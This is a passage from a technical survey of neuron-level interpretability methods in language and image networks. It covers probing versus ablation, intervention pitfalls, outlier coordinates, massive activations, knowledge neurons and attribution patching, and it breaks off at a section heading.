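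There are other rankings without a probe. Kryvosheieva and colleagues divide the difference between two averages by its standard error, which would put a and b ahead of c. They compare absolute activations, though, so they would overlook a unit that is at −1 for one class and 1 for the other. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins and calculates how much knowing the bin $B$ reduces the uncertainty, or entropy $H$, about the label $Y$:

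$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B = b)\, H(Y \mid B = b)$$

This can detect even a neuron whose class averages are identical. The paper compares this ranking with one based on zeroing each neuron and notes that the two can differ because the first involves no intervention.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers had usually evaluated a neuron ranking by measuring the same probe's accuracy on only the top 10 or 50 neurons. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe, so a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good.

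To separate the two, they tested the linear and Gaussian probes with seven rankings each: the three described above, their reverses, and a random one. They used multilingual BERT and 13 grammatical properties in nine languages, with word vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12. This gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In the rest, the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way.

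Antverg and Belinkov trace both surprises to the probes. The Gaussian probe memorises better than the linear probe, as shown by the smaller gap between its accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels. Memorising helps especially with parts of speech, because a small, fixed set of words such as "the" and "she" makes up much of the data. The Gaussian probe fails when few informative neurons follow a normal distribution, and its accuracy can then fall below what always guessing the most common label would achieve.

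Comparing rankings is fairer when the probe stays the same. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. The ranking based on class averages usually did worse than both. All three rankings were informative, since each probe was generally more accurate with a ranking than with its reverse.

### Zeroing the top neurons

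The second pitfall is that a probe can read information from a neuron that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top $k$ neurons of a layer for every word that has the property, then let the remaining layers predict the word at each of those positions.

They wanted the intervention to change the property and nothing else. Let $h$ be the original vector, $h'$ the changed one, and $D$ the rest of the model, which outputs a word. $L$ gives a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and $A$ gives its value for the property. A prediction counts as "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV) if

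$$L(D(h')) = L(D(h)) \quad \text{and} \quad A(D(h')) \neq A(D(h))$$

When the property is tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not. The CLWV rate is the share of all predictions that meet both conditions, and the error rate is the share that are wrong in any way. A large gap between the two means the intervention is damaging other information. The software that identified lemmas and values limited these experiments to English, Spanish and French.

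In most combinations, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When errors appeared, few were of the intended kind. The model tended to predict common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and sometimes a reversed ranking worked better than the original.

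This result is less surprising because the researchers did not mask any words, so the model could see the word it had to predict. To reproduce the Spanish word "gata" (female cat), the model needs vectors that still distinguish it from "gato" (male cat), so those vectors must contain its gender in some form. Zeroing neurons cannot remove the gender without also risking the loss of the word itself. Later layers can also read the gender from the feminine article "la" next to the noun. The experiment therefore shows that the model can copy a word without these neurons, but it doesn't test whether the model needs them to choose an adjective that agrees with the noun.

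### Moving the neurons towards the other value

The other intervention, which Antverg and Belinkov call translation (in the geometric sense), shifts each of the top $k$ neurons from the average for the current value $z$ towards the average for another value $z'$:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j \left( q_j(z') - q_j(z) \right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from a chosen number $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. They tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 12 and settled on 8.

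For gender in Spanish, translating the 50 neurons in layer 2 with the largest differences in class averages gave an error rate of 49% and a CLWV rate of 37%. Zeroing the same neurons gave 1% and 0%. The next table shows the CLWV rate in layer 2 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Class averages |
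|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

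The class averages, which had usually come last with the probes, now came first almost everywhere, and the Gaussian ranking came last or tied for last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the class averages pick out more of the neurons that the model uses, though they also found that these neurons affect more than the property being studied. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the class averages and the linear probe were about equal, and the Gaussian ranking was still behind. In models trained on a single language, the class averages led again in most cases.

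This comparison favours the class averages, however, because the translation uses the same differences that they rank by. The total distance that the translation moves the neurons is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, |q_j(z') - q_j(z)|$$

For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the class-average ranking makes this sum as large as any ranking can, because it gives the largest coefficients to the largest differences. Part of its advantage may come from changing the activations more. The reversed rankings had no effect on the output, but they are a weak control, at least for the class averages, because the translation barely changes the neurons at the bottom of that ranking. A fairer test would scale every translation to the same total distance. Without that test, the reversal between the probing and intervention results only suggests that encoded and used information differ, and it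 doesn't settle which ranking finds the neurons the model uses.

### Why zeroing and translation disagree

Suppose 200 coordinates are each at 0.1 for masculine words and −0.1 for feminine ones, and the later layers read gender by adding them up. (The figures are invented.) A masculine word has a total of 20 and a feminine word a total of −20. A researcher now intervenes on 50 of the coordinates in a masculine word:

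| Change to the 50 coordinates | New value of each | Total over all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 20 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 15 |
| Moving to the feminine average | −0.1 | 10 |
| Moving four times as far | −0.7 | −20 |

Zeroing the 50 coordinates fails to erase the gender because the other 150 still carry a strong masculine signal. Even setting all 50 to their usual feminine values does not change the gender. The large translation succeeds because it gives those 50 a stronger feminine signal than they ever normally carry, which outweighs the signal in the rest. It therefore adds information that those coordinates did not originally hold.

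A successful translation shows that later layers respond to these coordinates in a way that fits the property, since random damage would be unlikely to turn so many masculine words into their feminine forms. But it doesn't show that the model relies on the coordinates at their normal values, just as setting a tense neuron to −50 didn't show that for Bau and colleagues' translation model. Antverg and Belinkov's search over $\beta$ suggests that the size of the change mattered, because low values gave low CLWV rates.

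One way to limit the problem is to keep each neuron within its own range. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sets the neurons that respond to one concept to the 99th percentile of their activations over the dataset, and those for a competing concept to the 1st percentile. It then measures how this changes a probe's accuracy and the model's output. Each value is plausible for its neuron, but the combination may still be unnatural.

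### Selective units in image networks

Researchers had already argued about encoding and use in networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class, such as pictures of dogs, matter more than units with no obvious preference. They measured this preference with a class selectivity index,

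$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured the effect on the loss. In their convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the output of one detector applied across the image. Zeroing units did less damage than replacing activations with their means, perhaps because units with a ReLU nonlinearity often output zero anyway. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2.

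Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth may explain some of this, because selectivity rose with depth while ablations did more damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about many classes, gave similar results.

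In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that averaging over all classes hides what a selective unit does. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies pictures into 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Natural test sentences had similarly hidden the effect of the LSTM's singular unit.

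Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity reveals little about its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. With 365 classes, the largest drop will usually be above zero by chance alone, but chance would not explain why the classes that lost the most accuracy were the ones that contain beds or waterfalls.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) repeated the analysis with this measure and reported a significant but fairly weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant. Selectivity therefore suggests what a unit might do, but it takes an ablation to show whether removing the unit matters.

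Redundancy complicates both sides of the argument. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which ablating units one at a time gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, while ablating them cumulatively suggested that selective units help. The paper adds that ablation tests only a given network, so it cannot show whether networks need to develop selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks could do without class selectivity and that learning it sometimes made them worse. This doesn't conflict with the finding about the bed unit, because a trained network can depend on a selective unit even if a different training run would have solved the task without one.

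### Tests in large language models

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ranked units by how much their activation differed between two conditions, a method borrowed from brain imaging, where it is used to locate regions. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared activations on 10 stories about a person with a false belief and 10 about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic. They then zeroed the top 1% of units in the layers' outputs and tested the models on multiple-choice questions.

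Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing random units or those with the lowest activation. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest-activation units did the most damage. Zeroing the units from the arithmetic contrast also harmed performance on all three belief tests more than zeroing the units from the belief contrast.

The choice of stories may partly explain the result, since twenty are very few for finding a general ability, and Jamaa and colleagues call for broader sets. They also zeroed residual-stream coordinates, so the models may have kept the same information elsewhere, as multilingual BERT seems to have done. The result is therefore good evidence against using this contrast to find the units responsible for the ability, but weaker evidence that the models never use the units found this way.

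A large effect would not have been conclusive either. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise an earlier study that compared activations on sentences and on lists of non-words, zeroed the units that differed most, and concluded that they formed a language network. They argue that ranking units by differences in activation is likely to pick outlier coordinates, which can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these coordinates less precisely can severely damage the model, so zeroing them would impair its other abilities as well as language.

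The objection applies most clearly to raw differences, including Antverg and Belinkov's class averages, which rank the invented neuron c first. Dividing each difference by its standard error removes the effect of scale, so a neuron can't rank first just because its activations are large. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this, and mean-ablating the units they selected still had an effect, so outliers are a less likely explanation for their result.

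Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output avoids having to infer what the model uses from what its neurons encode. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, did this in GPT-2 XL for sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because", where the verb makes Gary the more likely cause. They selected neurons on one set of sentences and tested them on another. Zeroing the top 50 reduced the model's average preference for the expected continuation from 0.60 to 0.04, while zeroing 50 random neurons reduced it only to 0.57. Doubling the activations of the top 50 raised it to 3.47. These neurons matter for the answer, but they need not encode the type of verb, because they were selected for any contribution to the output.

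Even then, the choice of measure affects the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used a similar estimate to look for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models ablating the English neurons did not clearly harm English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed under a different estimate of importance.

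A probe's weights may still be useful in combination with other information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, using directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned from the model's activations. The directions most closely aligned with the probe's weights did not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. Combining the weights with activation statistics identified substantially more of the directions that did. This makes sense, because a large weight on a feature that hardly ever varies is weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs.

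A probe can also miss components that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image, and patched activations at single positions instead of in single neurons. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. If neurons behave the same way, ablating only the neurons that a probe ranks highest can reveal neurons that encode a property but are not used, but it will miss neurons that the network uses and the probe ranks low.

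## How much does one neuron matter in a transformer?

BERT base has 36,864 MLP neurons and 768 coordinates in the output of every layer. Most of them matter little individually, but zeroing a few particular coordinates ruins nearly everything the model does. Some better-known cases fall in between, such as entropy neurons, neurons that encode whether the model treats a statement as true, and agreement circuits of about 100 to 200 neurons.

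### Coordinates that BERT cannot do without

Each layer of BERT ends with a layer normalisation, which standardises the vector, multiplies each coordinate $\hat{x}_j$ by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias:

$$y_j = \gamma_j \hat{x}_j + \beta_j$$

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers, though they relaxed these limits slightly for two of their six models. BERT base has two such outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Setting $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero fixes the coordinate at zero for every token, so it is a zero ablation. They applied this ablation in all layers at once and measured the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text. The number of outliers is in brackets in the last column.

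| Model | Intact | One ordinary coordinate zeroed (average) | Worst outlier zeroed | All outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2) |
| BERT medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 3.21 (2) |
| BERT base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) |
| BERT large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) |

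RoBERTa typically assigns the right word a probability of about 14% when intact, 0.5% without its worst outlier, and 0.04% without both outliers. The paper's text says that removing one coordinate multiplies RoBERTa's loss by almost four, but its table shows that removing one multiplies the loss by 2.6 and removing both multiplies it by almost four. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, RoBERTa without its outliers also replaced words it could see with nonsense. With two randomly chosen coordinates removed instead, it filled in the missing words almost as well as when intact.

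The effects on specific tasks show how an ablation can mislead. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base on several language tasks and then zeroed the outliers. Zeroing coordinate 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, but by only 2.2 points on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For coordinate 381, the drops were 4.4 and 22.2 points. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation and usually take it as strong evidence that two brain regions have different functions. But zeroing 381 also lowered the score by 13.7 points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 10.8 points on recognising duplicate questions, and zeroing either coordinate damaged the language model in general. A researcher who had tested only the first two tasks might have missed this wider damage and reported a meaning neuron and a grammar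 neuron.

Kovaleva and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in GPT-2 large. Zeroing its most important coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six at once multiplied the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

They did not try mean ablation, which would have been informative. The outlier coordinates had abnormally large values for up to 95% of tokens, so zeroing them is a drastic change, and part of the damage may come from removing a constant, though the values may not be entirely constant. The term *outlier dimensions* also has more than one definition. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the dimensions to how common each token is, and counts a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it is unusually damaging on one benchmark task, so it is unsurprising that outliers matter under that definition.

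### Massive activations and super weights

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few activations in large decoder-only models can be 100,000 times as large as others. In LLaMA2-7B these massive activations occur in only two coordinates of the residual stream, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change from one input to the next, so they can't encode whether the subject was "boy" or "boys". Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as indispensable bias terms, constants that the model adds to its computation.

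These constants affect attention. An attention head weights each earlier token according to the dot product of the current token's query vector and the earlier token's key vector. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) explains that massive activations end up in the key vectors of their tokens, where they produce a large dot product with any query. The token becomes an attention sink, which receives a large share of the attention whatever the sentence is about. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this lets the model switch off attention heads when they are not needed, because attention to the first token adds little to their output. If an ablation removed the sink, the heads would presumably take in information from other words instead, which would disturb every kind of prediction.

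In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP controls whether massive activations appear. Its position is fixed for each model, and once the coordinate's value passes a threshold, the MLP's output contains massive activations.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that massive activations do not form when the architecture has explicit bias parameters that serve the same function, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that some other forms of normalisation eliminate them but leave the attention sinks in place. So a trained model's collapse when a coordinate is removed does not show that the task requires anything like that coordinate.

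The coordinate's normal value may not be the best one, even though setting it to zero makes the model collapse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing attention sinks completely made models worse, whereas weakening them moderately made models better. Testing only zero would have missed that improvement.

Super weights are an even smaller target. Each is a single entry in the matrix that maps an MLP's hidden layer back to the residual stream, so it carries one neuron's contribution to one coordinate. Removing one can ruin a model's output. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested whether training super weights can also teach a model something new, by training between 100 and 8,192 of them while keeping everything else frozen. This failed, so a weight can be essential to a model without being a useful place to store new information.

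If ablating a neuron severely disrupts everything a transformer does, this is a reason to suspect that the neuron helps keep the model working in general, rather than carrying specific information. Similarly, cutting a radio's power cable stops the news, even though the news doesn't travel through the cable.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons in BERT express a given fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They tested BERT base on 27,738 facts with prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for neurons at the masked position that contribute to the right answer.

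Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is held at $w$, and $\bar{w}$ its normal activation. The neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The middle expression, known as integrated gradients, adds up the small changes in probability as the activation grows from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. The last expression, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, is the total effect of zeroing the neuron. If BERT normally gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, but 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15.

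For each prompt, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the best one. A neuron selected on one prompt might respond to its wording instead of the fact, so the paper compared different phrasings and kept only the neurons that most of them shared. The cut-off for "most" started at 70% and moved in steps of 5 points until a relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13. This number is small partly because of the procedure, so it shouldn't be read as a discovery about how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

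Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the right answer may well still rank first. Dai and colleagues also zeroed neurons chosen only because they were very active on the same prompts. This lowered the probability by 1.5%, so being active is not enough for a neuron to have a large effect.

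Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons for their estimated effect when zeroed, so the fall in probability is not independent evidence that the neurons express facts. The same problem affected the emotion neurons in Llama. Better evidence comes from sentences collected from the web. With the answer masked, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (such as Ireland and Dublin), 0.019 in texts that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 in random texts. In individual examples, the activation also depended on the relation between the two. The Dublin neurons responded strongly to a sentence that called the city Ireland's capital, but hardly at all to one that recommended a visit.

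Some neurons are not specific to one fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. So nearly a third of the neurons for a fact such as Ireland's capital may have more to do with capitals in general, or with the kind of word that fits the blank, than with Ireland.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output weights of these neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, since many may be inactive. In another experiment, they set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero to erase a whole relation. For places of birth, this raised BERT's perplexity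 by 107% on the erased relation and by only 1% on other relations, which is good evidence that the edit mainly affected the intended relation.

### Do these neurons store knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same selection method to grammar. They used sentences in which BERT has to choose between a singular determiner ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those"), as in "Carl cures those horses". The method found one neuron for the singular forms and another for the plural forms. It selected the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun. Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts.

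Zeroing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict "these" and "those", as well as words that weren't used to select the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It made most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, even though that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", and is just more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

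They also point out that the neurons rarely determine the answer. On four sets of agreement sentences, ablation reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, from at least 97%. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The grammar result weakens the claim that the method identifies knowledge. By the formula above, a neuron scores highly if it raises the probability of whatever word the researcher chose, so the method would find neurons for almost any prediction. The neurons it finds for Dublin may still have something to do with Dublin. The effect on "scattered" is stronger evidence against the claim, because it shows that the plural neuron's behavior doesn't match the grammatical rule one would naturally use to describe it.

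The low success rates are harder to interpret. Accuracy can barely change even when the margin changes a lot, and BERT may have been very confident about most of these sentences. The evaluation of edits used much larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, and producing a particular new answer is harder than weakening the old one. Dai and colleagues' own success rate of 34.4% falls within the range that Niu and colleagues cite, so the two groups disagree more about what to call the neurons than about the numbers.

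Niu and colleagues found similar limits with ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP instead of single neurons. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still generated a sentence beginning "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". An edit that changed the fact, and not just the association between "Canada" and the words that follow, should have changed both sentences.

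*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looked for knowledge neurons in a model that handles both images and text, and compared several methods of selecting them. Suppressing the neurons chosen by one earlier method interfered least with other knowledge, but it also had less effect on the target knowledge. Low interference therefore does not necessarily mean that an ablation is specific, since suppressing a neuron that does very little will also leave other knowledge intact.

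### When a single ablation does almost nothing

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found hardly any effect from single neurons in GPT-2 small. The study used sentences with a blank that could be filled by a stereotypical word, a word expressing the opposite, or an unrelated one. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the word embeddings and of the vectors that attention and MLPs add to the residual stream, and not MLP neurons like those that Dai and colleagues tested. With $a_s$, $a_o$ and $a_u$ for a coordinate's activation on the three kinds of word, its score was

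$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_o} + \frac{a_s}{a_u}\right)$$

averaged over sentences. The highest score was about 700,000.

D'Souza then zeroed the 100 top-scoring coordinates of each type, one at a time. On average, zeroing a coordinate made the stereotypical word 0.01% less likely for embeddings and attention, and 0.03% less likely for MLP outputs. The largest reduction in the paper's table is 0.71%, although the text gives 2.38%, which doesn't match the table or its caption. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely. If the coordinates had nothing to do with stereotypes, about half of the ablations would be expected to do this, and even 41 out of 100 is consistent with chance.

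D'Souza concludes that stereotypes are spread redundantly over many neurons. That may be right, but the selection method could also explain the result. It scores coordinates by a ratio, which becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. A coordinate with an activation of 0.5 on stereotypes and 0.000001 on the other words would score 500,000, while one with activations of 5 and 1 would score only 5. The experiment shows that these 300 coordinates hardly matter individually, but coordinates with lower scores might matter more.

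In a second experiment from the same study, D'Souza trained a probe to distinguish stereotypical sentences from their opposites using the outputs of attention heads, then identified the roughly 400 coordinates on which the probe relied most. Removing them from the probe's input reduced its accuracy from about 73% to chance. Zeroing them in GPT-2 reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotype only from 55.97% to 55.85%, where 50% would mean no preference. As with multilingual BERT, the model did not depend on the neurons that the probe used.

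Some researchers ablate large groups of neurons from the start. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) selected neurons whose activations are higher for more story-like texts, finding 2,534 in GPT-2 small (6.9% of the MLP neurons) and 4,157 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.9%). Ablating the whole group raised the loss more on more story-like texts, with a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.65 in Llama, compared with almost zero for random groups of the same size. These correlations don't show how much the loss rose or how much any single neuron contributed, and Liu and colleagues accordingly limit their causal claims to the groups.

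### Ablating before or after training

The effect of an ablation also depends on whether the model can adapt to it through training. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT base to judge sentence similarity and then zeroed both outliers, its score fell by 44.1 points. When they zeroed the outliers before training, the score was only 1.6 points below normal, and no other task's score fell by more than 2.9 points.

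Ablating coordinates after training tests whether the finished model uses them, while ablating them before training tests whether a model can learn the task without them. BERT evidently could learn these tasks without its outliers, even though it relied heavily on them when they were available. If the model is retrained after ablation, the experimenter also has to keep the ablated weights at zero, or training may bring the neurons back.

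Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used both ablation and perturbation to study semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, and when. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent. Their models had to mark the part of the sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?" For each role, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for the main directions of variation in the MLP activations that separated it from other roles, then selected the neurons with the largest weights in those directions, up to 20 per layer.

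They trained four small models themselves, zeroed the selected neurons' weights, and then fine-tuned each whole model on the task. With the existing GPT-2 and Pythia models, they kept the weights fixed while training a small component that marks the answer, then zeroed the neurons without any more training. The table gives the change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the marked words match the right answer. Dashes mark combinations the paper doesn't report.

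| Model | Parameters (millions) | Ablation | Agent neurons: change on agent questions | Time neurons: change on time questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, tiny | 0.4 | before training | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own, small | 3.2 | before training | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own, base | 18.9 | before training | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own, medium | 56.7 | before training | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 | after training | −9.4 | −0.5 |
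| GPT-2 medium | 355 | after training | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia | 70 | after training | −8.3 | – |
| Pythia | 160 | after training | −1.5 | – |
| Pythia | 410 | after training | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Zeroing random neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia changed the score by at most 0.4 points. (The sizes given for the paper's own models don't include word embeddings.)

### Do the effects shrink as models grow?

In all three families, ablating agent neurons did less damage in larger models, and in Griffiths and Musolesi's own larger models it even helped. They suggest that larger models spread the information over more neurons, and that some of the selected neurons interfere. For time neurons, however, ablation did more damage in the larger GPT-2 model than in the smaller one, and Griffiths and Musolesi's own models show no trend. The table therefore doesn't support a general rule that neurons matter less in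 larger models.

Comparing GPT-2 small and medium cannot establish a general rule about model size, because any two models with different results will appear to show a trend. The difference in the agent effect is much larger than the variation between the five runs (±2.1 points in the small model and ±0.7 in the medium one), so these two networks almost certainly differ. But all the runs used the same two pretrained networks, which also differ in depth, width and starting weights. The results from the three Pythia models make it less likely that the difference for agents is due to chance, though they also include only one network of each size.

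The 14.4-point improvement in the largest of their own models is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a single run, in which the score on agent questions rose from 9.6 to 24.0. A model of the same size scored 65.8 on the full test, so something about this subset of questions, or how it was scored, made the starting score very low. In the tiny model, the score fell by only 2.9 points, but that took it to zero, so it could not have fallen further.

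The method of selecting neurons may also have worked less well in larger models. In their own four models, the two main directions of variation in the final layer accounted for 19.2% of the total variation in the smallest model and 7.3% in the largest. If the roles are harder to find among a larger model's main directions, the neurons chosen from those directions will be worse candidates, and ablating them will do less damage even if other neurons matter as much as they do in smaller models.

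These results are all for groups of up to 240 neurons in GPT-2 small and 480 in GPT-2 medium, so they don't directly measure how much one neuron matters at either size. A better test would be to train several models of each size from different starting weights, as Lakretz and colleagues did with their Italian LSTMs, then measure the effect of every neuron individually and compare the results.

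## How can millions of neurons be screened?

Lakretz and colleagues could zero every unit of their LSTM because it had only 1,300. Each intervention needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the network on one input, so the number of passes is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of inputs. For the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT base and 1,000 sentences, that is about 37 million passes. Testing each neuron separately at each token takes even more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 100 passes a second, that one prompt would take about ten months.

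### Estimating every effect at once

Suppose a researcher wants to know how changing a neuron's activation from $a$ to $a'$ would affect the margin $m$. On a given input, $m$ is a function of the activation, and a straight line approximates it near the current value:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Subtracting $m(a)$ from both sides gives an estimate of the effect:

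$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial a$ is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation when everything downstream can change too, so this estimates the total effect. A negative estimate means that the intervention lowers the margin. When $a'$ comes from another input, the method is called attribution patching.

Attribution patching is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradients for all the neurons in one backward pass. The method therefore needs two forward passes, to record $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass, however many neurons the network has.

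The invented number neuron from earlier had an activation of 2.6 after plural subjects and 2.4 after singular ones, and the network added this activation directly to the margin. The margin's gradient with respect to the activation is therefore 1, so the estimated effect of patching in the singular value is 1 × (2.4 − 2.6) = −0.2. This estimate is exact because the margin is linear in the neuron's activation.

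The choice of replacement value matters as much for an estimate as for a real intervention. Yavuz's 12 neurons hardly varied between questions. If $a'$ is taken from another question, $a' - a$ is therefore close to zero, and the estimate is too, even if the gradient is steep. The same neurons could score highly with $a' = 0$.

### When the slope misleads

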